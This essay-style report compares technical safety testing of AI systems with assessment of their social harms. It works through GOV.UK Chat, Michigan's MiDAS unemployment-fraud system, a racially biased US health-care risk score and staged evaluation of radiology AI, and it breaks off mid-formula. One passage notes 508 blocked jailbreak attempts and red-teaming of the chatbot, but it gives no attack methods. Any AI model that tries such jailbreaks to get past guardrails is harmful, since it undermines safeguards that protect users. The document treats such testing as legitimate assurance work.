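# Separating technical safety assessment of AI systems from assessment of their social harms

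## The two kinds of assessment and the question of which comes first

Technical safety assessment tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves reliably and within stated limits, based on its outputs, components and failures. Social harm assessment examines how the system affects the people who use it or are subject to it, as well as groups and institutions. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, draws a similar contrast. Technical approaches aim to make systems reliable, secure and obedient to instructions, and researchers mostly apply them before release. A "sociotechnical" approach examines the system within the society, politics and culture around it. The two kinds of work need different people and take different amounts of time, so an organisation has to decide whether the technical tests must finish before anyone looks for social harm.

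### A chatbot that answers questions about benefits

GOV.UK Chat answers the British public's questions about government services such as tax, visas and benefits. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, explains in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant official guidance and a large language model writes an answer from it. The chatbot draws only on published guidance, so it can tell a claimant the rules but cannot look up her claim.

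Most of the technical evidence about GOV.UK Chat consists of scored answers. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), subject experts and automated tools rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds on average. During two public pilots, users made 508 attempts to "jailbreak" it, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful reply, and its guardrails stopped them all.

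*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on assurance, uses the hypothetical case of a charity's AI agent that leaks no donor's details in 10,000 tests to separate four claims: that the testers saw no leak, that the agent passed its evaluation, that it will not leak in use, and that it cannot leak. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before. The 508 blocked attempts on GOV.UK Chat do not prove that every future attempt will fail. Even if future attempts resemble the past ones and are independent of each other, a true success rate of up to about 0.6% (roughly 3 divided by 508) would fit the record at the usual 95% confidence level. The figure offers little guidance on how the system would fare against a more skilled attacker.

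GDS's own data scientists did much of this work, with some outside help. According to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the team worked on guardrails and red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers) with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and with Anthropic. Anthropic also supplies the Claude models on which the chatbot now runs, so part of the assurance came from a supplier. The company has set a stricter standard for assessments of its own models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators know how evaluations go wrong and hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and announces employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Such teams deliver error rates, a list of failures to repair and a statement of the conditions under which the results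 hold.

Evidence from people takes longer to collect and is harder to combine. In the web pilot, GDS gave 99 people five timed tasks each, asked 15 people to keep diaries for a week, ran 30 hours of video interviews and observations, and analysed 576 surveys. Users reported that the chatbot saved them time and, in some cases, a phone call. Some wanted an adviser who could see their personal information. Of the app users who answered a later survey, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Those percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 survey responses that GDS lists for its app study, which is a small sample.

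All of this is user research, which covers only the most immediate part of social harm assessment. A claimant can be satisfied with an answer that omits the benefit she should have claimed. None of the eleven methods on GDS's list tracks whether a user is awarded or refused a benefit, or identifies people who never open the app. An accuracy score also cannot show whether the chatbot will relieve pressure on the government's other service channels. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that ministers hoped it would, when the app had 563,000 registered users.

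Research on SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, examines claimants' experiences in more detail. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), SNAP applicants described confusing instructions and caseworkers who interpreted the same policy differently, so applicants could not predict how an office would treat them. Assessment of social harms also includes experiments, such as a randomised trial mentioned in *Due Process on Hold* (2026). Accurate chatbots helped caseworkers in the trial answer factual questions, although how best to combine caseworkers and chatbots remained a crucial question. Social scientists, user researchers and caseworkers do these studies, which describe who gains or loses, how, and by how much.

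### Hazard, harm, risk and failure

Safety engineers have established terms for the steps between a faulty answer and harm to a person. Heidy Khlaaf set out many of them for AI in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits. The usage here follows that paper, with small simplifications.

A specification states what a system should do, including what quantity it should predict if it makes predictions. For example, GOV.UK Chat's specification would require it to answer only from published guidance. A failure is the system's inability to do what its specification requires, for example an answer that contradicts the guidance. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a tendency to leave out deadlines. The harm is what then happens to someone, such as a family going without money it was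 entitled to. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

An accuracy score supplies only a part of that sum. For the chatbot, one can write the probability of harm per answer as

P(harm) = P(defective answer) × P(harm, given a defective answer).

GDS's 90% figure puts the first factor, the chance that an answer is defective, at about 0.1. If one defective answer in fifty causes somebody to lose a payment, the product is 0.002, or two lost payments per thousand answers. The one-in-fifty rate is invented, and scoring answers can't supply the real rate, because it depends on whether people check the source, ring the department or give up. Estimating severity also requires knowledge of claimants' lives, since a late payment does more harm to a household without savings. The formula leaves out harm from answers that contain no defect.

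The calculation also ends with a value judgement. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant definition in safety science, that a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm, and notes that no universal standard determines which risks are acceptable. It adds that the field has traditionally counted harm to health, property and the environment, and has treated injustice as marginal, if it has considered it at all. Whether "safety" should cover more is a separate dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that it should include bias, privacy and economic harm.

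### Harm from a system that does what its designers intended

Khlaaf distinguishes safety from a system requirement, which states the functions that will satisfy somebody's intent or needs. She classes "value alignment", the effort to make AI systems' goals and behaviour fit human values, as a requirement, because intentions and needs are themselves subjective human values. Safety engineers, by contrast, ask how to prevent the system from harming its surroundings. Harm may follow from a failure to carry out the intent or from "the intent itself", so they assume that the system meets its specification, look for the hazards that remain, and add safety functions that make the harm rarer or less serious. Khlaaf argues that developers skip this step when they call a system technically safe because it does what its designers intended.

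Benefits advice shows why the step matters. One SNAP applicant in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* wanted to understand how Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, could affect food assistance. A chatbot might be specified to answer the question put to it accurately and briefly. Someone could ask it about one programme, get a correct answer, act on it and lose money under another. The system would have worked as specified, so a test suite that scores answers against the specification would record a success. The remedy is to change the specification, perhaps by adding a warning about other benefits whenever a claimant mentions a change of income.

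Passing a technical test shows that a system is reliable within stated limits, and calling the system "technically safe" overstates that finding. Khlaaf's distinction is not the same as the one between technical and social problems, though. A technical failure can cause social harm, as when a chatbot gives wrong answers mainly to people who write in poor English, and a machine that works as specified can still injure someone. Engineers who assess whole systems look for both failures and harms that occur without a failure. Even stating those limits requires knowledge of people, because Khlaaf wants assessors to define the conditions a system is designed for, including its users, the people the model judges, and characteristics such as age, disability and language.

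Developers' own definitions have moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of specific capabilities. The evaluator asks whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The definition covers both requests for harmful material and innocent requests where a mistake is dangerous, such as a question about a drug dose. Anthropic uses the results to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it needs, and where to direct further safety training and research.

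Under this definition, a model can do exactly what the user asked and still fail, so the definition is closer to Khlaaf's idea of safety than a test of obedience would be. But the evidence still comes from the model's response, not from what happens to the user. Anthropic reduces the matter to the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?", and whoever writes the marking scheme has to guess what a person will do next. A complete and correct reply about housing support could earn full marks even if a tired reader would give up by the third line. Whether the score captures the harm it stands for is a problem of construct validity. Anthropic shows some awareness of this problem in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, its guidance for a $5 million grant programme funding outside research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. There, Anthropic tells applicants to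 state precisely what they measure and to admit gaps in the evidence behind it.

### Four meanings of "technical safety first"

People who want technical safety to come first may have any of four things in mind:

1. The precondition claim: assessing social harms makes no sense until the system is known to work.
2. An order of evidence: technical tests are cheap, so they should run early and show where to look for harm.
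3. A gate: people may not come into contact with a system until it has passed its technical tests.
4. A priority: technical work has the better claim on money and staff.

These are easy to run together, and each can be true while the other three are false.

When the precondition claim holds for a system, it fixes the order of the two assessments, but proving that the system works might still take a long, expensive trial that reveals nothing about who stands to lose. A gate protects nobody if the only users are volunteers who know that the tool is experimental and will not act on its answers. Two engineers might finish the technical part in a month, while the social study needs years and most of the budget. The precondition claim also looks doubtful as a general rule, and the strongest cases for it involve systems that never worked at all. Before any chatbot works, a researcher can learn from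 the SNAP applicants how the existing process burdens them and what they would want from a chatbot.

Cheap tests can be a good guide without being a precondition for anything. If a day of scoring showed that GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers clustered around disability benefits, researchers would have good reason to interview disabled claimants early. Interviewing other claimants would still make sense, and the finding wouldn't settle who may use the chatbot in the meantime or how to split the budget.

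The gate is a rule about protecting people, and GDS's conduct shows how it can stand without the precondition claim. Government Transformation's *Government chatbot trial reveals accuracy issues* reported that in the first trial, with 1,000 invited users, 70% found the answers useful and 65% were satisfied, but accuracy and reliability problems had to be fixed before wider use. GDS was right to hold the chatbot back, but testing it before it worked well enough had still shown that most users liked it, which is a reason to worry about how readily they notice mistakes. GDS also applied the gate in stages. Government Digital Service (2026) describes the approach as "Scan > Pilot > Scale", and more than 10,000 people had used the chatbot in pilots before its release to app users in May 2026.

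Priority is a judgement about where the next pound does the most good. A department whose chatbot is already in public use might spend four fifths of its assessment budget on accuracy, because one answer in ten still falls short, and the rest on interviews in the same months. That could be sensible even if the tests were expensive and did not help predict where harm would occur. Refuting the precondition claim therefore does not refute the case for a gate, and a department with a strict gate may still divide its budget badly.

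### Dividing the work

The case for a division of labour is mostly practical. Scoring answers against benefit rules and interviewing anxious claimants take different skills. Tests are also easier to repeat. GDS designed its chatbot to allow switching to newer models, and the team can rerun an accuracy benchmark after every switch but could hardly repeat a diary study each time. A division also makes clear who is responsible for what. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world that count as the system, usually those the designer controls. If they draw it too tightly, nobody addresses some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, the designer has to address risks it cannot control.

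The entanglement objection to this is that technical behaviour and social effects cause each other, so nobody can fully assess either of them alone. Fearnley and Habli cite an argument by Weidinger and colleagues that there is a "sociotechnical gap" in AI risk assessment, because assessors concentrate on data and model design even though human and systemic factors help to determine the risk. GOV.UK Chat is a small example. Users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers, and they liked a version that displayed the start of an answer while the model was still writing the rest. Acting on that preference would require GDS to redesign how some of the safety guardrails work, and the 508 blocked attempts would then be evidence about an older system.

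## Michigan's benefit-fraud detector and a US health-care risk score

The best support for the precondition claim comes from systems that never worked, and Michigan ran one for almost two years. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which administered unemployment benefits and searched for people who had claimed them fraudulently. Bridge Michigan (2024) put the cost at $52 million. The software was simple. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five of the people accused, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded.

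### From a wage discrepancy to an accusation

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. It recorded claimants as having intentionally misled the agency if they missed the deadline or ticked certain answers, even if they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. Fraud requires intent, which the software could not establish. MiDAS then issued notices demanding repayment, plus a penalty of up to four times the sum. Anyone who neither appealed within 30 days nor paid could lose tax refunds and part of their wages.

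Many people never saw the questionnaire. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in another opinion in the case that MiDAS reviewed six years of past claims. It therefore sent the questionnaire to people who had stopped drawing benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. The form did not include the reason for the suspicion.

Some of the discrepancies came from the agency's own arithmetic. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants drew benefits by the week. When neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable weekly figures, the agency spread the quarter's wages evenly across its weeks, as its consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended. A worker who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the nine in which she honestly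 claimed benefits. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014.

CSG had also advised that an examiner review each decision the software proposed, but the agency let MiDAS finish cases without an examiner. In the file of another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, status changes made within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. were marked "batch", the label for an automatic step.

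### How many of the accusations were false

The agency overturned 93% of the 22,427 cases in its first review, FOX 17 reported in *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). The union newspaper Michigan Building Trades reported in *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) that the review found no fraud in 20,965 of those cases.

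A fuller review followed in August 2017. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, which by then ran unemployment insurance, published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Staff re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and staff reversed 85% of the fraud findings. In the other 22,589, an investigator had looked at the case after the computer opened it, and staff reversed 44%. In total, staff reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Many findings were therefore wrong even after human review, but the 44% doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency may have sent them a different sort of case.

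In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended fraud, so MiDAS was often right about the overpayment. The agency's logic trees treated a claimant's failure to respond as proof of fraud. MiDAS followed these rules, so a tester who compared its outputs with them would have found little wrong.

The sums were large for people who had been out of work. The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. It took almost $6,000 from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds. Mendyk conceded she had misreported her wages but said it was a mistake. Three of the five plaintiffs filed for bankruptcy.

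### How the litigation ended

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that an agreement in an earlier federal suit codified the new practice. The legislature also barred fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The 2017 review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million.

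Compensation took longer. A class action, *Bauserman v. State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, and the Michigan Attorney General (2022) noted that the court's 2019 decision had reduced the number of people eligible. The parties settled for $20 million, and the Court of Claims gave final approval on January 29, 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan put the number of people sharing the money at about 3,200, an average of about $6,250 each before lawyers' fees, whereas the agency's review had covered allegations against 49,910 people.

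The *Cahoo* plaintiffs did worse. The trial court refused to let them sue on behalf of a class, and in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit granted two agency supervisors immunity. The appeals court reasoned that the agency had not cut off benefits the four remaining plaintiffs were drawing, but had collected money months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal. It found that no clearly established law forbade this, and did not decide whether the notices were constitutional. Claims against FAST and CSG were still pending then.

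### Functionality as a "necessary first step"

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) open *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with MiDAS and the bankruptcy of Brian Russell, whom the state took two years to clear of fraud. They argue that functionality, roughly whether a product does what it is for, is a "necessary first step" towards protecting people from algorithmic harm. Only a product that works has benefits to weigh against its harms, so one that doesn't work should not be on the market.

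Raji and colleagues think that critics of AI often don't check whether a system works. Auditors of hiring software, for instance, check that the tool selects protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for other groups, but rarely check whether its scores predict anything about the job. A coin toss would tend to pass such an audit. Research that trades accuracy against fairness similarly assumes that the "accurate" model was measuring something worthwhile. Raji and colleagues use Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on the seller's exaggerated claims.

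The argument is most convincing for tasks that no software could perform. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, calls such products "Impossible AI" and recommends a "functionality-first approach" to them. His examples include software that claims to read emotions or criminal tendencies from a face. When the first draft of the EU's AI Act proposed little more than telling people that emotion recognition was in use, critics objected that such rules could legitimize a practice with hardly any scientific basis. Asking whether a detector of criminal faces is equally accurate for every race assumes that it can work at all.

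Raji and colleagues also argue that anti-discrimination law, consumer protection and due process become easier to apply once someone has shown that a product fails, and that "suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". The Michigan litigation only partly supports this. The state had admitted tens of thousands of wrong findings by 2017, yet the class action ran for nearly nine years, and the federal appeal depended on when people had received notice and what they had lost by then, rather than on the error rate.

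"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" concedes that it cannot define functionality precisely. Fitness for the intended use is an incomplete definition because some intended uses are impossible. Living up to the vendor's claims is also inadequate, since the vendor may choose a specification that does not solve the problem. "Meeting stakeholder expectations" is too broad because it includes the wider ethical concerns that the paper tries to keep separate. The paper therefore catalogues the ways in which products fail.

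| Group | Kind of failure | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring "criminality" from a face |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from records that depend on where police already patrol |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition that marked 97% of UK English-test recordings as suspicious |
| | Implementation | An Idaho formula for disability assistance, built on data so faulty that two-thirds of the records had to go |
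| | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that an accidental wave could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with what not to do |
| | Adversarial attack | 3D-printed masks that fool face recognition |
| | Unanticipated interaction | Las Vegas police running face searches on unsuitable photographs |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capability | "AI" bookkeeping that accountants largely did by hand |
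| | Misrepresented capability | Face recognition marketed with a lower confidence threshold than its maker later said police should use |

MiDAS would fit more than one of Raji and colleagues' categories of failure. Its default finding of fraud was a design failure, and their category of missing safety features includes benefit systems without a working appeals process. Their use of "functionality" therefore covers the office that handles complaints as well as the code.

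The researchers built the table from a public repository of AI incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals. From more than 800 cases, they kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was claimed to be AI, machine learning or data-driven and the reported harm came from its failure. They tagged each case with the part or cause that had failed, and merged the tags over a series of meetings. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of failure exist, but it cannot show what share of AI harm comes from failures, because the researchers had removed harm from any other cause. Dividing 283 by 800 does not give that share, because the filter also dropped systems that were not claimed to be AI, and the repository counts news stories regardless of whether ten people were harmed or 40,000.

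### Sorting incidents by cause

A count that starts from all incidents gives a better idea of the proportions. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes six mechanisms. Three involve an intention to harm: harmful design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failure, failure of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed.

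Hoffmann tested the scheme on 200 incidents drawn at random from the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,200. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism did, which implies a share of roughly 38% to 51% across the whole database. Hoffmann concludes that organisations keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot reliably serve. Raji and colleagues were right that plain failure is a leading cause of harm, but the other 111 incidents in the sample involved no AI failure.

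Chicago's gunshot detector shows how a working system can do harm. The police department deployed ShotSpotter, a network of acoustic sensors, in 2016. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number. Officers then took longer to set out for and reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest. A test of whether the sensors can distinguish gunshots from fireworks would not have measured that delay. Hoffmann recommends impact assessments for this kind of harm, done before deployment and in consultation with the people affected.

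Hoffmann's percentages describe reported incidents. The database relies on journalism, so it favours striking events, and she suspects that it under-represents integration harm. Slow effects, such as students' overreliance on AI, rarely appear as incidents.

The categories also depend on which part of a case the analyst examines. Raji and colleagues class the UK voice-recognition case as a design failure. Hoffmann puts it under human oversight, because two employees of the testing company had to agree to invalidate a result, and they invalidated more than half the tests. Both descriptions are accurate. Hoffmann also counts biased output as an AI failure, which matters for systems whose predictions are correct but whose effects are unequal.

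### A score that predicted what it was supposed to predict

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a commercial risk score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science* in 2019. US health systems and insurers used the score to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The score used a year of insurance data, but not the patient's race, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year.

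The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital for 2013 to 2015. They could therefore compare the later costs and the health of patients with the same score. Costs were about the same for both races at every level of the score, so the system met its specification, but Black patients were sicker than white patients at the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

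This happened because the score predicted spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year, largely because they had less access to care. A score that accurately predicted spending therefore ranked them as healthier than they were. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

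The researchers also used the same data to train one model to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness model. Both figures were well below the 46.5% benchmark, which came from a simulation that used every patient's actual level of illness. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess of illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

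### Whether the score "worked"

A defender of the precondition claim can reply that the score did not work. The hospital bought it to find the patients who most needed help, not just to predict next year's bills, and it was bad at finding them. Raji and colleagues take this view and list the study among their examples of products that do not work, although they describe the system as one for assigning hospital beds.

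The reply rests on construct validity, since cost was standing in for need. A little algebra shows why an accurate prediction of cost can still be a poor guide to need. Suppose that a patient in group *g* has need *N*, and that the health system spends *a* dollars on each unit of need in that group. The patient's cost is then

C = a<sub>g</sub> × N.

A programme that admits everyone whose cost exceeds a cut-off *c* admits people in group *g* whose need exceeds c / a<sub>g</sub>. If *a* is 1 for white patients and 0.8 for Black patients (invented figures), a Black patient has to be 25% sicker than a white patient to be admitted. Predicting cost C perfectly would not change that gap, and detecting it requires measuring need N separately.

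The reply is right that the score failed at something important, but to find that failure a tester would have to answer questions that belong to social harm assessment. She would need a view of what the programme is for, because "need" can mean several things. The programme might serve the sickest patients, those whom extra nursing would help most, or those whose emergency admissions it could prevent, and each aim would produce a different list of patients. She would also have to know that the health system spends unequally on equally ill people, which is a finding about society, and she would need a reason to compare patients by race. If a technical tester has to settle all this before reporting that the system works, then following the rule "first find out whether it works" already involves much of the inquiry that the rule was supposed to postpone.

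Measurement theory does not solve this problem. On construct validity, Raji and colleagues cite Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), which includes "consequential validity", concerning what happens when people use a measurement, as a component of construct validity. The score met the vendor's specification. It is easiest to fault if functionality means meeting stakeholders' expectations, but Raji and colleagues reject that definition as too broad.

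MiDAS raises the same difficulty in a milder form. It too followed its rules, and people can call it broken only by holding it to a standard from outside the software. That standard was a legal one. Because the penalty was for intentional deception, a reviewer could read a file and decide whether the evidence showed any. No statute defines which patients most deserve a nurse's time. This may be why hardly anyone disputes that MiDAS failed, while people can still argue about whether the health-care score "worked".

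One could answer that engineers always get their requirements from somebody else, so doctors and patients could define need, and engineers could write that definition into the specification and test the system against it. This is good advice, and the retrained models show that it is practical. But it puts an inquiry into people's lives before the technical test, and the precondition claim requires the opposite order. One round of inquiry also doesn't settle the matter, because a count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed. People with poor access to care get fewer diagnoses, so the improved score may still understate their need. Another option is to assess the effect on patients at a later stage, as specialists in medical imaging do with their ordered levels of evidence. The cost score would then pass the technical stage, and one could no longer claim that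 it never worked.

Taken literally, the precondition claim fails even for MiDAS. Before the launch, an assessor could have asked, without knowing the error rate, what would happen to a claimant who moved house and missed the letter. Evidence of harm also came before evidence about accuracy. Claimants, their lawyers, a local television station and a member of Congress drew attention to the false accusations before the state published its reviews.

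A narrower principle does hold up, namely that nobody should credit a system with benefits until someone has shown that it has them. This is all Raji and colleagues need for their conclusion that products which do not function "should not have the opportunity to affect people's lives", which amounts to requiring that a system be shown to work before it is used. In Michigan, that check would have taken little work. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a reviewer who pulled 50 of them at random would have expected to find about 42 errors, and could have done so before any notices went out. Amsterdam's officials later checked their own welfare-fraud model for bias before piloting it. Fifty files would not have been enough for the health-care score, where the researchers needed thousands of patients' records and the idea of comparing illness with cost.

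## Medical imaging software, assessed in ordered levels

Radiologists have used a version of "technical first" assessment for more than thirty years. It goes back to arguments among doctors over how to show that a new kind of picture helps patients. The arguments were about computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to make cross-sectional pictures of the body and which American hospitals widely adopted in the early 1970s. Lijmer, Leeflang and Bossuyt (2009), in *Proposals for a Phased Evaluation of Medical Tests*, trace the first answers to a committee of the American College of Radiology, which separated a picture's effect on the diagnosis from its effects on treatment and on the patient's health.

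Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, extended these distinctions into six levels, from image quality up to the costs and benefits for society. They hold that efficacy at each lower level is "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for efficacy at higher ones. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, adapted the levels to AI software, and the measures below come mostly from their version.

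### The six levels, applied to a lung-nodule detector

A lung nodule is a small spot on a chest scan, usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. In *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system* (2022), Murchison, Ritchie and colleagues tested Veye Chest, a marketed program that finds and measures nodules, on 337 old CT scans from a Scottish hospital. Some of the team worked for Aidence, which developed the program. The study's results cover the first three levels.

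Level 1, technical efficacy, concerns whether the software can do the task at all. Typical measures are its error rate and whether it gives the same result twice. Veye outlined 95% of the nodules.

At level 2, diagnostic accuracy, testers compare the software's findings with a reference standard, which for Veye was the majority view of three chest radiologists. They usually report sensitivity (the share of real nodules the software finds) alongside a count of false alarms. At its most sensitive, Veye found 95.9% of the nodules large enough to need follow-up but made 10.9 false alarms per scan, a rate Murchison and colleagues consider unworkable in a clinic. At one or two false alarms per scan, it found 82% to 89%.

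Level 3, diagnostic thinking, concerns whether the software improves the doctor's judgement. Researchers usually compare radiologists working with and without it. In a study by Murchison and colleagues, radiologists found 71.9% of the nodules unaided and 80.3% with Veye, while their false marks rose from 0.11 to 0.16 per scan. This part of the study used 273 scans containing 269 nodules, so radiologists using the software found about 23 more nodules and made about 14 more false marks. Only two radiologists did these readings, and no patient's care depended on them.

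The study did not assess the remaining three levels. Level 4, therapeutic efficacy, would measure whether patients have biopsies, operations or follow-up scans because of the software. Level 5 covers patient outcomes such as survival, illness and quality of life. Since most nodules are benign, few of the 23 extra ones would be cancers, and a trial would have to weigh the benefit of finding those few against the worry and repeat scans that the others cause. At level 6, societal efficacy, economists would compare the cost of licences and extra scans with the health gained, usually measured in quality-adjusted life years (years of life, weighted by how healthy they are).

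Level 6 is narrower than its name suggests, because van Leeuwen and colleagues define it as an economic analysis. An average cost per year of life doesn't show which patients benefit. The health-care risk score that ranked sick Black patients too low might have passed levels 5 and 6 on its average results, unless someone had broken those results down by race.

### RADAR and the local hospital

*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* (Boverhof, Redekop and colleagues, 2024) keeps the six levels and matches each to a type of study. Levels 1 and 2 come before clinical use and need only a set of scans or a simulated trial on digital patients. Levels 3 to 5 mostly need randomised trials, or cohort studies that follow patients with and without the software. Level 6 needs an economic evaluation.

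RADAR's levels are also more strictly ordered than the original's. Each level is "foundational for the next", and Boverhof and colleagues consider further assessment redundant if a system fails at level 1. In their example, software for stroke care has to process brain scans reliably before it can find a blocked artery. Finding the blockage can speed up the diagnosis, which can lead to more operations to remove clots, and so to less brain damage. This order applies the precondition claim at each step, whereas Google DeepMind's evaluation layers for AI models have no required order.

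RADAR's new seventh level, local efficacy, covers whether the earlier results hold in a particular hospital, with its own patients, equipment and routines. *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection*, a Japanese study of a marketed detector, provides the kind of information a hospital would want. The software found 96 of 100 nodules on screening scans from 43 people with lung cancer, but 300 of the 396 marks it made, all of which someone has to review, were not nodules.

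Two of the methods at this level cover matters that the first six levels leave out. A budget impact analysis shows who pays and who gains, which may be different departments. In a multi-criteria decision analysis, local people choose the criteria, which can be legal, social or ethical as well as medical, and score the software on each. Social questions therefore enter RADAR only at the last level, and their inclusion depends on what the hospital chooses to assess.

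Boverhof and colleagues also describe a cautious way to introduce the software. It first runs in "shadow mode", reading real patients' scans without influencing their care, so the hospital can learn from its own cases before letting the software affect treatment. A small trial of the new workflow follows, and then full use with continuous monitoring, because accuracy can decline as scanners and patients change. This monitoring requires assessors at level 7 to keep returning to the questions of level 2.

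### What marketed products have behind them

Software that reads medical images needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union. In 2020, Van Leeuwen and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers on 100 CE-marked products. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) did the same for the 173 products on sale in March 2023, and *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) did so for 16 lung-nodule products on sale in January 2025.

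| | 100 products, 2020 | 173 products, 2023 | 16 lung-nodule products, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products with any peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% | 63% |
| Products with evidence at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% | 50% |
| Papers that measured accuracy (level 2) | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Papers at level 3 or above | 22% | 24% | about 26% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% | 7% |

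The middle column's paper figures cover only the 421 papers that the second review added. The 22% for 2020 is the later team's count. Van Leeuwen and colleagues had put 27% of the same 237 papers at level 3 or above, so sorting papers into levels takes some judgement.

Products gather evidence as they age. Of the 85 products in both general reviews, 39% had a paper in 2020 and 81% had one in 2023, and the share with evidence at level 3 or above rose from 20% to 43%. But the mix of research hardly changed. About a quarter of papers covered more than accuracy in both periods, and the small fall in independent papers, those with no vendor funding or staff, could be chance.

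"Level 3 or above" also makes the record look better than it is. For the lung-nodule products, 15 of the 60 studies reached level 3 and one reached level 4. None measured patient outcomes or costs to society, and only 40% used scans from lung screening, the use the review was assessing. Six products had no published evidence, and results from competing products cannot fill that gap. *Comparison of AI software tools for automated detection, quantification and categorization* tested two nodule detectors on scans from the same 946 people, and one of them found more of the nodules and had a larger share of correct marks.

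### Whether low accuracy makes the higher levels pointless

The logic behind the ordering is easiest to see as a product of three factors. Suppose that a detector leads radiologists to find *d* extra cancers per 1,000 scans, that doctors change the treatment in a share *c* of those cases, and that each change brings an average health gain of *h*. The benefit is then

B = d × c × h.

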